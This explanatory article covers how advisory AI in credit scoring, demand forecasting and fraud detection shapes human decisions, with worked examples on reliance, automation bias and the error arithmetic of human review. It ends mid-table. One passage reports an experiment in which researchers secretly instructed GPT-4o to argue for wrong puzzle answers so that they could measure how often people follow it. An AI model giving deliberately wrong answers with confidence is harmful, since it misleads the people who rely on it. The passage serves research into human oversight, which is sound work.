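# Decision-support AI in finance, supply chains and risk analysis: how advice that executes nothing shapes high-stakes decisions

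## What advisory AI is and how its output reaches a decision

Advisory AI is software that informs a decision but executes nothing itself; a person formally makes the decision. A bank's scoring model estimates the chance that an applicant will default, and a loan officer grants or refuses the loan. A retailer's forecasting system estimates next month's sales, and a planner places the order. The reviewer is the person who sees the output and accepts, changes or rejects it. An override is any decision that departs from the system's recommendation, from refusing a recommended loan to slightly lowering a forecast.

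The practice is much older than the current interest in AI. The OCC (1997), the US regulator of national banks, raised concerns about credit scoring models, reporting that the first models were more than fifty years old and that their use had risen steeply across all forms of retail credit. Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text in response to text, have since added written analysis to the scores and forecasts.

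A person's signature on a decision is poor evidence that the decision was entirely theirs. Researchers criticize reviewers both for following AI advice they should have rejected and for changing advice they should have left alone.

### Advice and action

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can have a different level of automation at each stage. In lending, a system acquires information when it pulls an applicant's payment history from a credit bureau, and analyses it when it turns that history into a probability of default. It selects a decision when it attaches "approve" or "decline" to that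 probability, and implements the decision when it releases the money. Advisory AI may automate all of acquisition and analysis and part of selection, but a person carries out the implementation.

Whether a product advises or acts often depends on its settings. A fraud system is advisory when it flags a payment for an investigator, but it acts when it is set to block the card on its own. A stock system that sends its proposed order to the supplier at noon unless a planner objects also acts, because the order goes out even if the planner hasn't looked at it.

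The EU's AI Act covers systems that give advice as well as those that make decisions. Its definition of an AI system, quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), lists predictions and recommendations alongside decisions as outputs. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) explains that the Act excludes some systems from its high-risk class because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. These may include systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for an assessment. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft guidelines to mean that human involvement alone cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on the system's intended purpose, though the degree of involvement can support an argument that the system's role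 is limited or preparatory.

### Four forms of output

A credit score is a number that represents how likely someone is to repay. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores a person by assigning them to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming they will behave as the group did. A score built this way does not reflect facts outside the chosen characteristics, such as a job offer the applicant received yesterday. Such facts are private information when the reviewer has them and the system does not.

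A demand forecast estimates a quantity, such as 1,200 jars of honey in December. A fraud alert flags a single case. For example, if a card used for years to buy groceries in one town is used to buy three telephones abroad within an hour, the system puts the payment on an investigator's list. As with a score, someone can often check later whether a forecast or an alert was right.

A written investment or risk memo is harder to evaluate. A fund manager might ask a language model to assess a company from its annual report and receive a three-page memo concluding that the company can carry its debt. The memo contains figures, calculations and opinions, and it reflects choices about what to mention. Even if every sentence is accurate, the memo can mislead by leaving out a loan that falls due in March.

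### Four routes from output to decision

The simplest way advice shapes a decision is by supplying the starting figure. The planner who receives the forecast of 1,200 jars knows that a television chef has just praised the brand, adds 150 and orders 1,350. The company's records show an override. They don't show that the same planner, starting from last December's sales and the same news, might have ordered 1,800, because the planner never worked out that number. Researchers measure the forecast's influence as the weight on advice, which runs from 0 for someone who keeps their first estimate to 1 for someone who fully adopts the advice. Calculating it requires a first estimate, which people often don't make in ordinary work.

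Advisory output also filters which cases people review. Suppose a fraud system scans 100,000 payments overnight and raises 80 alerts. Investigators spend the day on those 80 and may dismiss every one as a false alarm, but they cannot override the system on a payment they never open. Their catch rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that they correct, is therefore zero for any fraud among the other 99,920, however careful they are. Lenders also use scores as filters. The FDIC (2007), which insures US bank deposits and supervises banks, lists among the usual purposes of credit bureau scores screening people for pre-approved offers and deciding whether to buy whole loan portfolios. People who are screened out get no offer, without any loan officer deciding to reject them.

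A lender that sets a threshold decides what a score will lead to before any particular case arises. It may rule that officers refuse applicants who score below 600 and seek a second signature for those between 600 and 660. The officer applies the rule, but most of the judgment went into the cut-off, which other people chose without knowing the applicant. Lenders can still override the result in either direction. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, a vendor's guide for lenders, calls an override low-side when the lender treats an application more favourably than its algorithm did and high-side when it treats it less favourably. Overrides can count against the lender, though. The guide cites the Federal Reserve's examination manual, which treats having few exceptions to policy as a mark of strong risk management, so an officer who often departs from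 the score may look like a problem even if each override was right.

A credit score can settle a decision that someone else formally makes, as *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) shows. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its contractual partners made the actual decisions. The German court that referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had found that banks refused consumers with an insufficient score in almost all cases. On those facts, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision under European data protection law, because it played a determining role in whether credit was granted. If only the bank's refusal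 had counted as a decision, an applicant could not have demanded an explanation from the agency, and the bank generally could not have given one because it does not have the information. The ruling depends on lenders drawing "strongly" on the score, so a lender that treats it as one consideration among several is a different case.

In the remaining route, output becomes an input to a later model or report. In its 2007 guidance, the FDIC already noted a movement to integrate models and scores across the whole life of an account. A bank can calculate a default probability when someone applies, then use it to help set the interest rate and credit limit and to estimate losses on the portfolio. Written output spreads more casually. For example, an analyst copies a growth figure from a language model's memo into a spreadsheet, a colleague quotes the spreadsheet in a board paper, and the board's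 members cannot tell where the figure came from. According to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines assess linked systems as one if the provider intends their joint output to materially influence a decision about an individual, unless the components are genuinely separable.

### One loan file, from score to committee

In practice the routes combine. Take an invented but ordinary case, a bakery that asks its bank for €300,000 to open a second shop.

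1. A credit bureau's score for the owner goes into the bank's own model together with the company's accounts. The model puts the chance of default at 3 per cent, which is grade 5 on the bank's ten-point scale, where 1 is safest. Influence enters as an input to a later model, since nobody at the bank knows how the bureau weighed the owner's history.
2. Bank policy refuses grades 8 to 10 without a full review and sends grades 4 to 7 to an analyst. The bakery gets a human reader because of its grade. Threshold and filter work together at this point.
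3. The analyst opens the file and sees the grade before anything else. She asks a language model to draft the credit memo, and the draft describes a moderate risk. It does not mention that the lease on the existing shop ends in eight months, a fact in the notes to the accounts. The grade and the draft are now her starting point.
4. She knows the street and expects the new shop to do well, so she moves the grade to 4 and records her reason. This is an override that rests on private information. It is also a change of one step from a figure that she did not produce.
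5. A pricing model converts grade 4 into an interest rate, and another model converts it into a provision for losses. Both are further inputs downstream.
6. The credit committee receives two pages with the grade, the rate, a summary of the memo and a recommendation to approve. Its members sign.

The grade, the rate, the provision and much of the memo all derive from one estimate and one analyst's adjustment, so their agreement adds little, even though they look like separate reasons to the committee. A member who wanted to challenge the loan would have to ask about the lease unprompted. If the bakery defaults, the loss will show up in the accounts, but the bank cannot discover which grade 8 applicants it was wrong to refuse, because they never get a loan to repay.

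### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means following wrong advice when the reviewer could have done better. Under-reliance means rejecting or altering advice that was better than the reviewer's own judgment. Both definitions depend on whether the advice was better or worse than what the reviewer would have decided alone, which is also how *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) sorts outcomes. Reliance differs from trust, which is an attitude. An employee may distrust a system and still follow its advice because the employer expects it.

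Many researchers use a looser standard, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) calls the traditional view. It counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance and every rejection of correct advice as under-reliance. By this standard, a loan officer who accepts wrong advice has over-relied on the system even if she would have made the same mistake without it. Under the stricter appropriateness view, people decide before they see the advice, so researchers can tell who changed their decision afterward and how. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this method to distinguish four outcomes.

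| First judgment | Advice | Reviewer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Keeps the first judgment | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Switches to the advice | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Switches to the advice | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps the first judgment | Incorrect self-reliance, a form of under-reliance |

When a person's first judgment agrees with the advice, an observer cannot infer reliance, since the person might have ignored the system and reached the same decision. Researchers who take the dominance view, which Raees and Papangelis found in fewer studies, include those cases and assess whether the technology's influence on the final decision did good or harm.

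Almost every forecast is wrong by some amount, so forecasts need to be judged by how wrong they are. Forecast value added is the amount by which a human adjustment reduces the error. If the honey planner raises the forecast from 1,200 jars to 1,350 and customers want 1,400, the error falls from 200 to 50 and the value added is 150 jars. If customers want 1,250, the error grows from 50 to 100 and the value added is minus 50.

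Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of information. The idea comes largely from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, described two kinds of error that can follow from it. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it, as when an investigator assumes a payment is clean because there was no alert. They make a commission error when they follow a directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or despite that information. For example, an analyst might refuse a borrower because of a low score although the bank statements in the same file show a steady surplus. Skitka set out to determine whether people who make commission errors never look at the other information or look at it and discount it. The difference matters for design because a prompt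 to open the bank statements helps only an analyst who had not opened them.

Usage of the term "automation bias" varies. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, so the term covers both the tendency and its result. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, connects automation bias with complacency, a lapse in monitoring that the review associates with other tasks competing for the operator's attention.

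Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm, often after seeing the algorithm err. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this name to forecasters' habit of choosing a human over a statistical algorithm even when the algorithm predicts better. People also override algorithms for other reasons. The analyst who upgraded the bakery had a reason that the model could not have included, and a record of her override alone would not show whether she was averse, well informed or mistaken. The same person can also show both tendencies, approving a hundred scores without reading them and then distrusting the model for a month after one conspicuous failure.

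### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory provides a way to calculate how much weight a piece of advice deserves, which gives a standard for judging what people do with it. Controlled experiments can show cause and effect because the experimenter knows the right answer, records the first judgment and decides who receives wrong advice. Their weakness is realism, since nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited lay people or crowd workers, and some only simulated the AI. In field studies, researchers observe trained staff with real money at stake, but they usually have to reconstruct what those staff would have done alone, and they have no outcomes for refused loans. Tests of language models' advice measure its quality but not whether anyone would follow it. A case report can trace one wrong output through an organisation to the loss it caused, but it doesn't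 show how common such losses are. Surveys record what firms and employees report about their own practice, and rules set out what regulators expect of them, but neither establishes how reviewers work day to day. Trials of review designs compare ways of presenting advice or organising the check on it, and can show whether a change helps reviewers catch a larger share of errors or only leads them to alter more of the output, including correct answers.

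## Theories of how much weight advice deserves and why people misjudge it

A planner with her own estimate and a system's forecast has to combine them into one number. Statisticians solved this problem for pairs of forecasts decades before anyone applied the solution to people and AI. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of that work, credits the solution to Bates and Granger, who in 1969 looked for the mix of two forecasts whose error varies least. Their solution also gives a standard for judging people who review a system's advice, as long as the reviewer's judgment is a number and neither source is too high or too low on average.

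### The best weight for two estimates

Let h be the typical size of the person's error, measured as a standard deviation, and m the typical size of the machine's. Let r be the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 when knowing one error would not help anyone guess the other, and it approaches 1 when the two sources tend to miss in the same direction at the same time. If the planner puts a weight w on the machine's forecast and 1 − w on her own, the error variance of the combination, which is the square of its typical error, is

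w²m² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·h·m

Plotted against w, this is a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero, so 2wm² − 2(1 − w)h² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·h·m = 0. Solving for w gives the best weight on the machine:

w = (h² − r·h·m) / (h² + m² − 2·r·h·m)

Suppose the planner's forecasts typically miss by 20 jars and the machine's by 10. If the errors are unrelated, the best weight on the machine is 400/500, or 0.8. The combined forecast then typically misses by about 8.9 jars, so including the planner's forecast helps even though her typical error is twice the machine's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the machine is 300/300, or 1.0, and her forecast adds nothing. A correlation that high is plausible if she and the system used the same sales history.

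Even if her errors are unrelated to the machine's, the planner improves on the machine's forecast only if she gives it a weight between 0.6 and 1. If she weights the two forecasts equally, she will miss by 11.2 jars, which is worse than using the machine's forecast alone.

*The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, shows that both weights lie between 0 and 1 only while the correlation is below the smaller spread divided by the larger, here 10/20. Above that point, the forecast with the larger spread gets a negative weight. With a correlation of 0.7, the best weight on the machine is about 1.18 and the planner's is about -0.18, so if the machine forecasts 1,200 jars and the planner 1,300, the best estimate is 1,182. Her higher figure is evidence that the machine's forecast is also too high, because the two share their mistakes and hers are larger. Few reviewers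 would think of using their own opinion this way.

Overlap does much less damage when the two sources are about equally good. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) reproduces an example from Bates and Granger in which two statistical models predicted the miles that airline passengers flew in 1953. The models had error variances of 196 and 188, and a plain average of their forecasts had a variance of 150, a fifth lower than the better model's. Averaging helped even though these figures imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the models' errors, which is higher than the correlation that made the planner useless.

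In practice, people have to estimate h, m and r from past errors. Claeskens and colleagues show why the resulting "optimal" weights often do worse than a plain average: estimating the weights adds error of its own. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the extra variance as the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the gap between the two forecasts. For the planner with unrelated errors, the gap has a variance of 500. Suppose her weight on the machine's forecast averages 0.8 but varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, for reasons unrelated to the case. This adds 0.04 × 500 = 20 to a variance of 80. The total is 100, the same as the machine's variance alone, so her inconsistency cancels the benefit of including her forecast.

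The formula also counts an error of 50 jars too many the same as an error of 50 too few. *Forecast combinations* reports that the best weights depend strongly on how much more one kind of error costs than the other. This version of the formula is therefore unlikely to suit a shop that loses far more from an empty shelf than from leftover stock.

### How far people move toward the advice

To compare people with the standard, researchers need to know the weight they used. The usual measure is

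weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) apply the weight-on-advice measure to advice from algorithms. If the honey planner intends to order 1,800 jars but orders 1,350 after seeing a forecast of 1,200, she has cut her order by 450 jars. That is three quarters of the 600-jar gap between her original plan and the forecast, so her weight on advice is 0.75.

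The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and unstable when the two are close. If the advice is 1,200 jars, a planner who moves from 1,190 to 1,195 has a weight of 0.5, even though five jars is a small change. A group average of 0.5 could mean that everyone moved halfway towards the advice, or that half the group ignored it and the other half copied it.

Whether 0.75 is a good weight depends on what the planner's own estimate is based on. It is close to the best weight if her errors are unrelated to the system's, and too low if she only looked at the same sales history. It may be much too high if she knows about the television chef and that information isn't in the system's data.

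### One weight for every case

That last possibility points to a mistake that a formula with fixed h, m and r cannot capture, because a reviewer's accuracy relative to the machine changes from case to case, depending on whether she has private information. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong propose that people nevertheless give advice roughly the same weight in every case, which they call naive advice-weighting.

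Suppose the system forecasts 1,200 jars in each of two months, and the planner always gives its advice a weight of 0.75. In an ordinary month she has no special knowledge, but her own rough guess is 1,400, so she orders 1,250. The extra 50 jars are noise. In the month of the broadcast she correctly expects the chef's praise to add 600 jars to demand, so she guesses 1,800 but orders only 1,350, which leaves her 450 short. With a constant weight, she adjusts the forecast when she has no reason to and adjusts it too little when she has an excellent one.

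One habit can therefore produce both complaints researchers make about reviewers. Researchers will find that participants follow the system too closely in cases where they have information it lacks, and override it needlessly in routine cases, even with the same participants in both studies. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that the habit raised prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent in an online demand-forecasting experiment.

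In this example, it is better to leave the forecast alone in the ordinary month and add 600 in the other. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* builds on this idea by proposing that firms ask people how much the algorithm should change its figure to account for information it did not use, instead of asking them for a complete forecast. In the paper's mathematical models, this question leads to more accurate predictions when people's judgments contain random error. A plausible reason is that someone who restates the whole forecast adds her own random errors about trends and seasons, which the algorithm had already handled. The question assumes that she knows what information the algorithm used, and a planner who wrongly believes it ignores Christmas will count the Christmas rush twice.

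### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines double counting. It divides the effect of advice into its marginal value, which is the improvement a perfect reasoner would get from the advice beyond what she already knows, and a behavioural penalty, which is the loss from using the advice badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the marginal value.

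A system's marginal value can differ greatly from its performance alone. An accurate model that reads the same documents as an analyst may add almost nothing to her judgment. Conversely, if a disease is very rare and treatment requires high confidence, a doctor's observations and an AI system's reading of the laboratory data may each be too weak to justify treatment, but strong enough together. The system with the best test score may therefore help a firm's staff less than a lower-scoring one built on different data.

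The penalty in this model comes from correlation neglect, which means treating advice as independent evidence when it partly repeats one's own. In the earlier example, the planner's typical error is 20 jars, the machine's is 10, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5, so she should adopt the machine's forecast outright. If she assumes that the errors are unrelated, she gives the forecast a weight of 0.8, and her typical error is 10.6 jars instead of 10. That is still far better than 20, her typical error without advice. If the planner's typical error is instead 10 jars and the machine's is 20, she should ignore the machine. Under the same mistaken assumption, she gives it a weight of 0.2, and her typical error rises from 10 jars to 10.6, so the forecast leaves her worse off.

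Amin and colleagues work out what follows as the AI improves, for different degrees of overlap:

- With little overlap, even people who neglect the correlation gain from advice, and the pair beats either alone until the system becomes good enough to do better without them.
- With moderate overlap, a weak system makes people worse, so the firm should withhold its advice until it improves.
- With heavy overlap, advice never helps. The best arrangement passes directly from the person alone to the machine alone.

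Better systems do not remove the overlap in this model, because a system that draws on a fixed pool of sources gets better at reading them without adding new ones. The conclusion that full automation eventually performs best also rests on the assumption that people keep using the advice as badly as before. The model covers only decision quality and leaves out other reasons for wanting a person in charge, such as having someone who must answer for a refused loan.

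There is some evidence that professionals make this mistake. Radiologists in a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz failed to account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's, and also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own (abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023).

Anchoring makes the overlap worse. People who start from a figure and adjust it tend to stop too soon, so their answer stays too close to that figure. The figure can also affect how they read the other evidence. An analyst who has seen "grade 5, moderate risk" may blame a fall in the bakery's profits on a bad summer, while an analyst who hasn't seen the grade would have wondered about the business. The first analyst's opinion already contains much of the model's, even though she regards it as her own. If she then averages it with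 the model's output, she counts the model twice, and her errors will be more like the model's than if she had worked alone. The natural remedy is to write down a judgment before seeing the advice, which also supplies the first estimate for the weight-on-advice formula.

### Why checking fades

Calculations of how much weight a reviewer gives advice assume that the reviewer has already formed an estimate. Automation bias begins earlier, when the reviewer relies on the system's output instead of looking for other evidence, partly because looking takes effort.

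A proper check of a credit file might take twenty minutes and cost the bank €20. If 5 per cent of the system's outputs are wrong and a reviewer who checks will catch 40 per cent of those, she makes one useful correction in every 50 checks, at a cost of €1,000. If the system improves until only 1 per cent of its outputs are wrong, each correction takes 250 checks and costs €5,000. Checking small loans would then no longer be sensible. The reviewer may stop well before that point, since she puts in the time and effort while the bank bears the loss. An observer couldn't tell a reviewer who has made this calculation from one who trusts the system blindly.

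The design of advice can determine which cases a person reviews. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider that sees a detailed score and advises a person who can pay a fixed cost to open a review. Both bear part of the cost of mistakes. Because of the fixed cost, the provider does best by designing its advice around the points at which the person would start or stop reviewing, and leaving out finer distinctions between scores. The resulting categories can combine cases from opposite sides of the cut-off for immediate action, so the person cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one, even though the provider can.

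*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, combined complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, into one model based on attention. It links lapses in monitoring to competing tasks, which are routine in most credit and fraud departments.

Rare errors make it harder for checking to compete with a reviewer's other work for her attention. If she handles 30 files a day and the error rate is 5 per cent, she sees three wrong outputs every two days. At 0.5 per cent, she sees one about every seven working days, and if she catches 40 per cent of them, she finds one about every seventeen. For more than three weeks, every careful check ends with her agreeing with the system. Her other work shows results sooner, so she shifts her attention toward it without deciding to. When a wrong output does arrive, she may open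 the right document and still miss the problem, so a log showing that she opened it is weak evidence that she checked it carefully.

Shared responsibility can further reduce the effort people put into checking. If two colleagues must both sign a file, each may assume the other has read it, and a reviewer can rely on an AI system in the same way. The bank may then wrongly believe that each file has been checked twice.

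### Outcomes that nobody sees

Many of these habits are hard to correct because reviewers often can't learn from experience when the machine was right. *Is your machine better than you?*, by de Véricourt and Gurkan, studies a decision-maker who supervises a machine over a long series of high-stakes tasks, such as deciding whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy reveals whether the patient was ill, but if the supervisor decides against one, she doesn't find out. Because the stakes are high, she mostly does what looks best for each patient and doesn't experiment to test the machine. She may therefore never learn whether its recommendations are better than her own.

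Lending has the same structure. Suppose that a model recommends approval for 1,000 applicants. The officer refuses 100 of them and grants 900 loans, of which 45 go bad. Every failure she sees is a case where she followed the model. Suppose also that 95 of the 100 people she refused would have repaid, the same share as among those she approved. The people she refused were then no riskier than the rest, but the bank's records don't show this. She could review her work honestly and conclude that the model is too lenient and that she should overrule it more often.

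When a loan officer grants a loan that the model would have refused, the bank's records later show whether the borrower repaid. They can't show whether an applicant she refused would have repaid, so a lender can discover that its officers are too generous much more easily than that they are too strict.

ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), the business school's account of research by de Véricourt and Gurkan, points out that systematic overriding need not come from algorithm aversion. The supervisor in their mathematical model updates her belief about the machine by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, so her failure to learn does not depend on prejudice or faulty reasoning. Telling her to trust the machine more would give her no new information.

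The theory fits demand forecasting less well. A planner finds out how many jars the shop sold and can compare that with the system's forecast and her own, unless the shop ran out and stock limited sales. If planners keep making harmful adjustments for years, hidden outcomes can't be the main reason. Constant weighting may explain it better, or perhaps nobody makes the comparison.

### When review adds errors

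All these habits combine to determine how well the review step works. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 5 per cent of them wrong, so that without review there are 500 errors. Reviewers then check every case, catching 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overriding 3 per cent of the correct outputs.

The reviewers correct 200 of the 500 wrong outputs, which leaves 300. They wrongly change 3 per cent of the 9,500 correct outputs, which adds 285 errors. The review therefore raises the number of errors from 500 to 585, an increase of 17 per cent.

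These reviewers are reasonably good at spotting errors, since they are about thirteen times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one. But only 200 of their 485 overrides, or 41 per cent, were right, because correct outputs are nineteen times as common as wrong ones.

For review to reduce the number of errors, the corrections must outnumber the spoiled cases:

catch rate × 500 > false override rate × 9,500

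Dividing both sides by 500 shows that the catch rate must exceed 19 times the false override rate, which means that more than half of all overrides must be right. With a false override rate of 3 per cent, reviewers would need to catch more than 57 per cent of the wrong outputs. With a catch rate of 40 per cent, they could wrongly override at most 2.1 per cent of the correct ones.

The 19 comes from the system's accuracy, since it is 95 per cent divided by 5 per cent. The same reviewers can be valuable beside a poor system and harmful beside a good one:

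| Share of outputs wrong | Catch rate must exceed the false override rate by a factor of | Errors in 10,000 cases without review | Errors after review (catch rate 40%, false override rate 3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 2,000 | 1,440 |
| 10% | 9 | 1,000 | 870 |
| 5% | 19 | 500 | 585 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 357 |

These reviewers reduce errors as long as the system is wrong in more than about 7 per cent of cases. A bank that switches to a better model and leaves the review unchanged could bring the error rate below that level without noticing.

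Counting errors treats them all as equally serious, but they rarely are. If an uncaught error costs *a* times as much as a spoiled case, meaning a correct output that a reviewer wrongly changes, the catch rate has to exceed only 19/*a* times the false override rate. If an uncaught error costs €10,000 and a spoiled case €1,000, the factor falls to 1.9, which the reviewers easily exceed. Without review, the errors cost €5 million. With review, 300 uncaught errors and 285 spoiled cases cost €3.285 million, so the bank saves €1.715 million before paying its reviewers, even though it makes more mistakes than before. If a spoiled case costs twice as much as an uncaught error, the factor rises to 38 and the review clearly loses money.

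Reviewing fewer cases can also help. If the bank can pick out 2,000 cases that contain 300 of the 500 errors, 15 per cent of the outputs in that group are wrong. At the same rates, reviewers would correct 120 errors and spoil 51 correct outputs, and the total would fall from 500 to 431. The 200 errors outside the group would remain, so the gain depends on being able to tell where the system is likely to fail. The rates may also change. Reviewers who know the cases are suspicious may catch more errors, or they may see errors in outputs that are correct.

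### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

When a review step performs badly, a firm may tell its staff to trust the system less, or to trust it more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why either instruction may miss the problem. It begins with a contradiction in how researchers describe reliance, in which the same group can appear to rely on AI both too little and too much. If people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, they seem to have followed the advice too little. Yet when researchers look at the individual mistakes in such studies, they often find that most came from accepting wrong advice.

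Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by defining reliance as the rate at which people follow the AI when its recommendation differs from what they would have decided alone. They then compare four scores.

An invented set of 100 loan files illustrates the comparison. In each file, the loan officer and the model disagree about whether the applicant will repay, so exactly one of them is right. The model is right in 90 per cent of the 60 files with complete accounts and 40 per cent of the other 40, where the business has recently changed.

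1. The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the model or always following the officer. Always following the model gives 54 + 16 = 70 correct decisions.
2. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses everything visible in the file to choose between the two. She follows the model on the complete accounts and the officer on the changed businesses, which gives 54 + 24 = 78. Her reliance rate is 60 per cent.
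3. The officer's actual score comes next. She follows the model in 70 per cent of the files of each kind, because she doesn't distinguish between them, and gets 58 right.
4. The last score belongs to an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the model as often as the officer does, in 70 files, but may choose which ones. She takes the 60 with complete accounts and ten of the rest, and gets 76 right.

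The officer falls 20 short of the benchmark. Only 2 of the 20 (78 − 76) come from following the model too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 18 (76 − 58) come from following it in the wrong files, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 8, so that results from different experiments can be compared.

Judged only by how often she follows the model, this officer over-relies on it, at 70 per cent against an ideal of 60. If her manager persuades her to follow it exactly 60 per cent of the time, but she still doesn't tell the two kinds of file apart, her reliance rate will match the ideal while her decisions get worse, with her score falling from 58 to 54.

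Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they reanalysed an experiment with questions from the US law-school admission test. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. That experiment could not have shown that people and AI do better together, however well participants used the AI's advice.

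The method, like the weight on advice, requires a record of what each person would have decided alone. Its ideal decision-maker can only choose between two answers, so it suits an approval better than a forecast that a planner can adjust by any amount. The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because one calculated from known outcomes can reflect patterns that no reviewer could have used. Guo and colleagues used this more generous benchmark for their main results and confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious one that groups similar cases.

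## Controlled experiments on people who receive AI advice

In some experiments on AI advice, participants give their own answer before they see the advice. Others include a comparison group that gets no advice.

### Following wrong advice

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, ran a paid interactive experiment that they deliberately did not tie to any profession. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to follow it even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. This often left them worse off and also harmed third parties.

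In other experiments, participants choose whether to ask for advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In a similar puzzle, a jar and its honey cost €11 together, and the honey costs €10 more than the jar. Many people would say the jar costs €1, but it costs 50 cents.

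In the first study, 359 people came to a university laboratory. The researchers gave 121 of them no help and the other 238 a chat window with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Hidden instructions made the model argue, at random, for the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on others.

Participants opened the AI assistant's chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. People without the assistant solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong, including puzzles where they never opened the chat. People with the assistant rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, against 65 for the group without help, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong.

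The 80 per cent figure overstates the harm, because the assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and the group without it got more than half of the puzzles wrong. By the strict definition, people over-relied only on puzzles that they would otherwise have solved. The best estimate of that loss is 14 points, the fall in the average score from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent when the assistant was wrong. When it was right, the score rose by 25 points. An assistant that is right half the time would therefore lift the average score to about 51 per cent. If people responded to advice in the same way however accurate the assistant was, one that was right on more than 36 per cent of the puzzles would leave them better off than no assistant.

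Shaw and Nave call the pattern cognitive surrender, in which people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from automation bias, which they link to specific errors, because they think people who surrender stop deliberating altogether. But the experiments recorded answers, which would look the same whether someone worked at a puzzle and got stuck before taking the assistant's answer or never tried to solve it. In the first study, participants with higher scores on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the wrong answers. They may have deliberated more, or they may only have noticed the wrong answers because they could solve the puzzles.

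Wharton Executive Education (2026) says the findings matter to anyone who manages people. However, the puzzles were very different from a credit file. They came with no documents to check, and the researchers told online participants not to use outside aids, so nobody could investigate a doubtful answer the way a careful analyst would investigate an odd credit grade.

### Deadlines, bonuses and feedback

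In their second study, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of time pressure, which reviewers with a queue of cases also face. They gave 228 of 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and let the rest take as long as they liked. Everyone had the assistant on all the puzzles except one. On that one, the time limit cut the share of right answers from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who used the assistant at least twice, those under the time limit solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. A correct assistant therefore more than made up for the time limit. The researchers found no reliable evidence that people under the time limit were worse at telling the assistant's good advice from its bad advice.

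The third study added a bonus for 238 of its 450 online participants, who earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had solved it. This group rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without bonuses or feedback, and adopted slightly more of its right ones.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles that people solved.

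| Group | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third study, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
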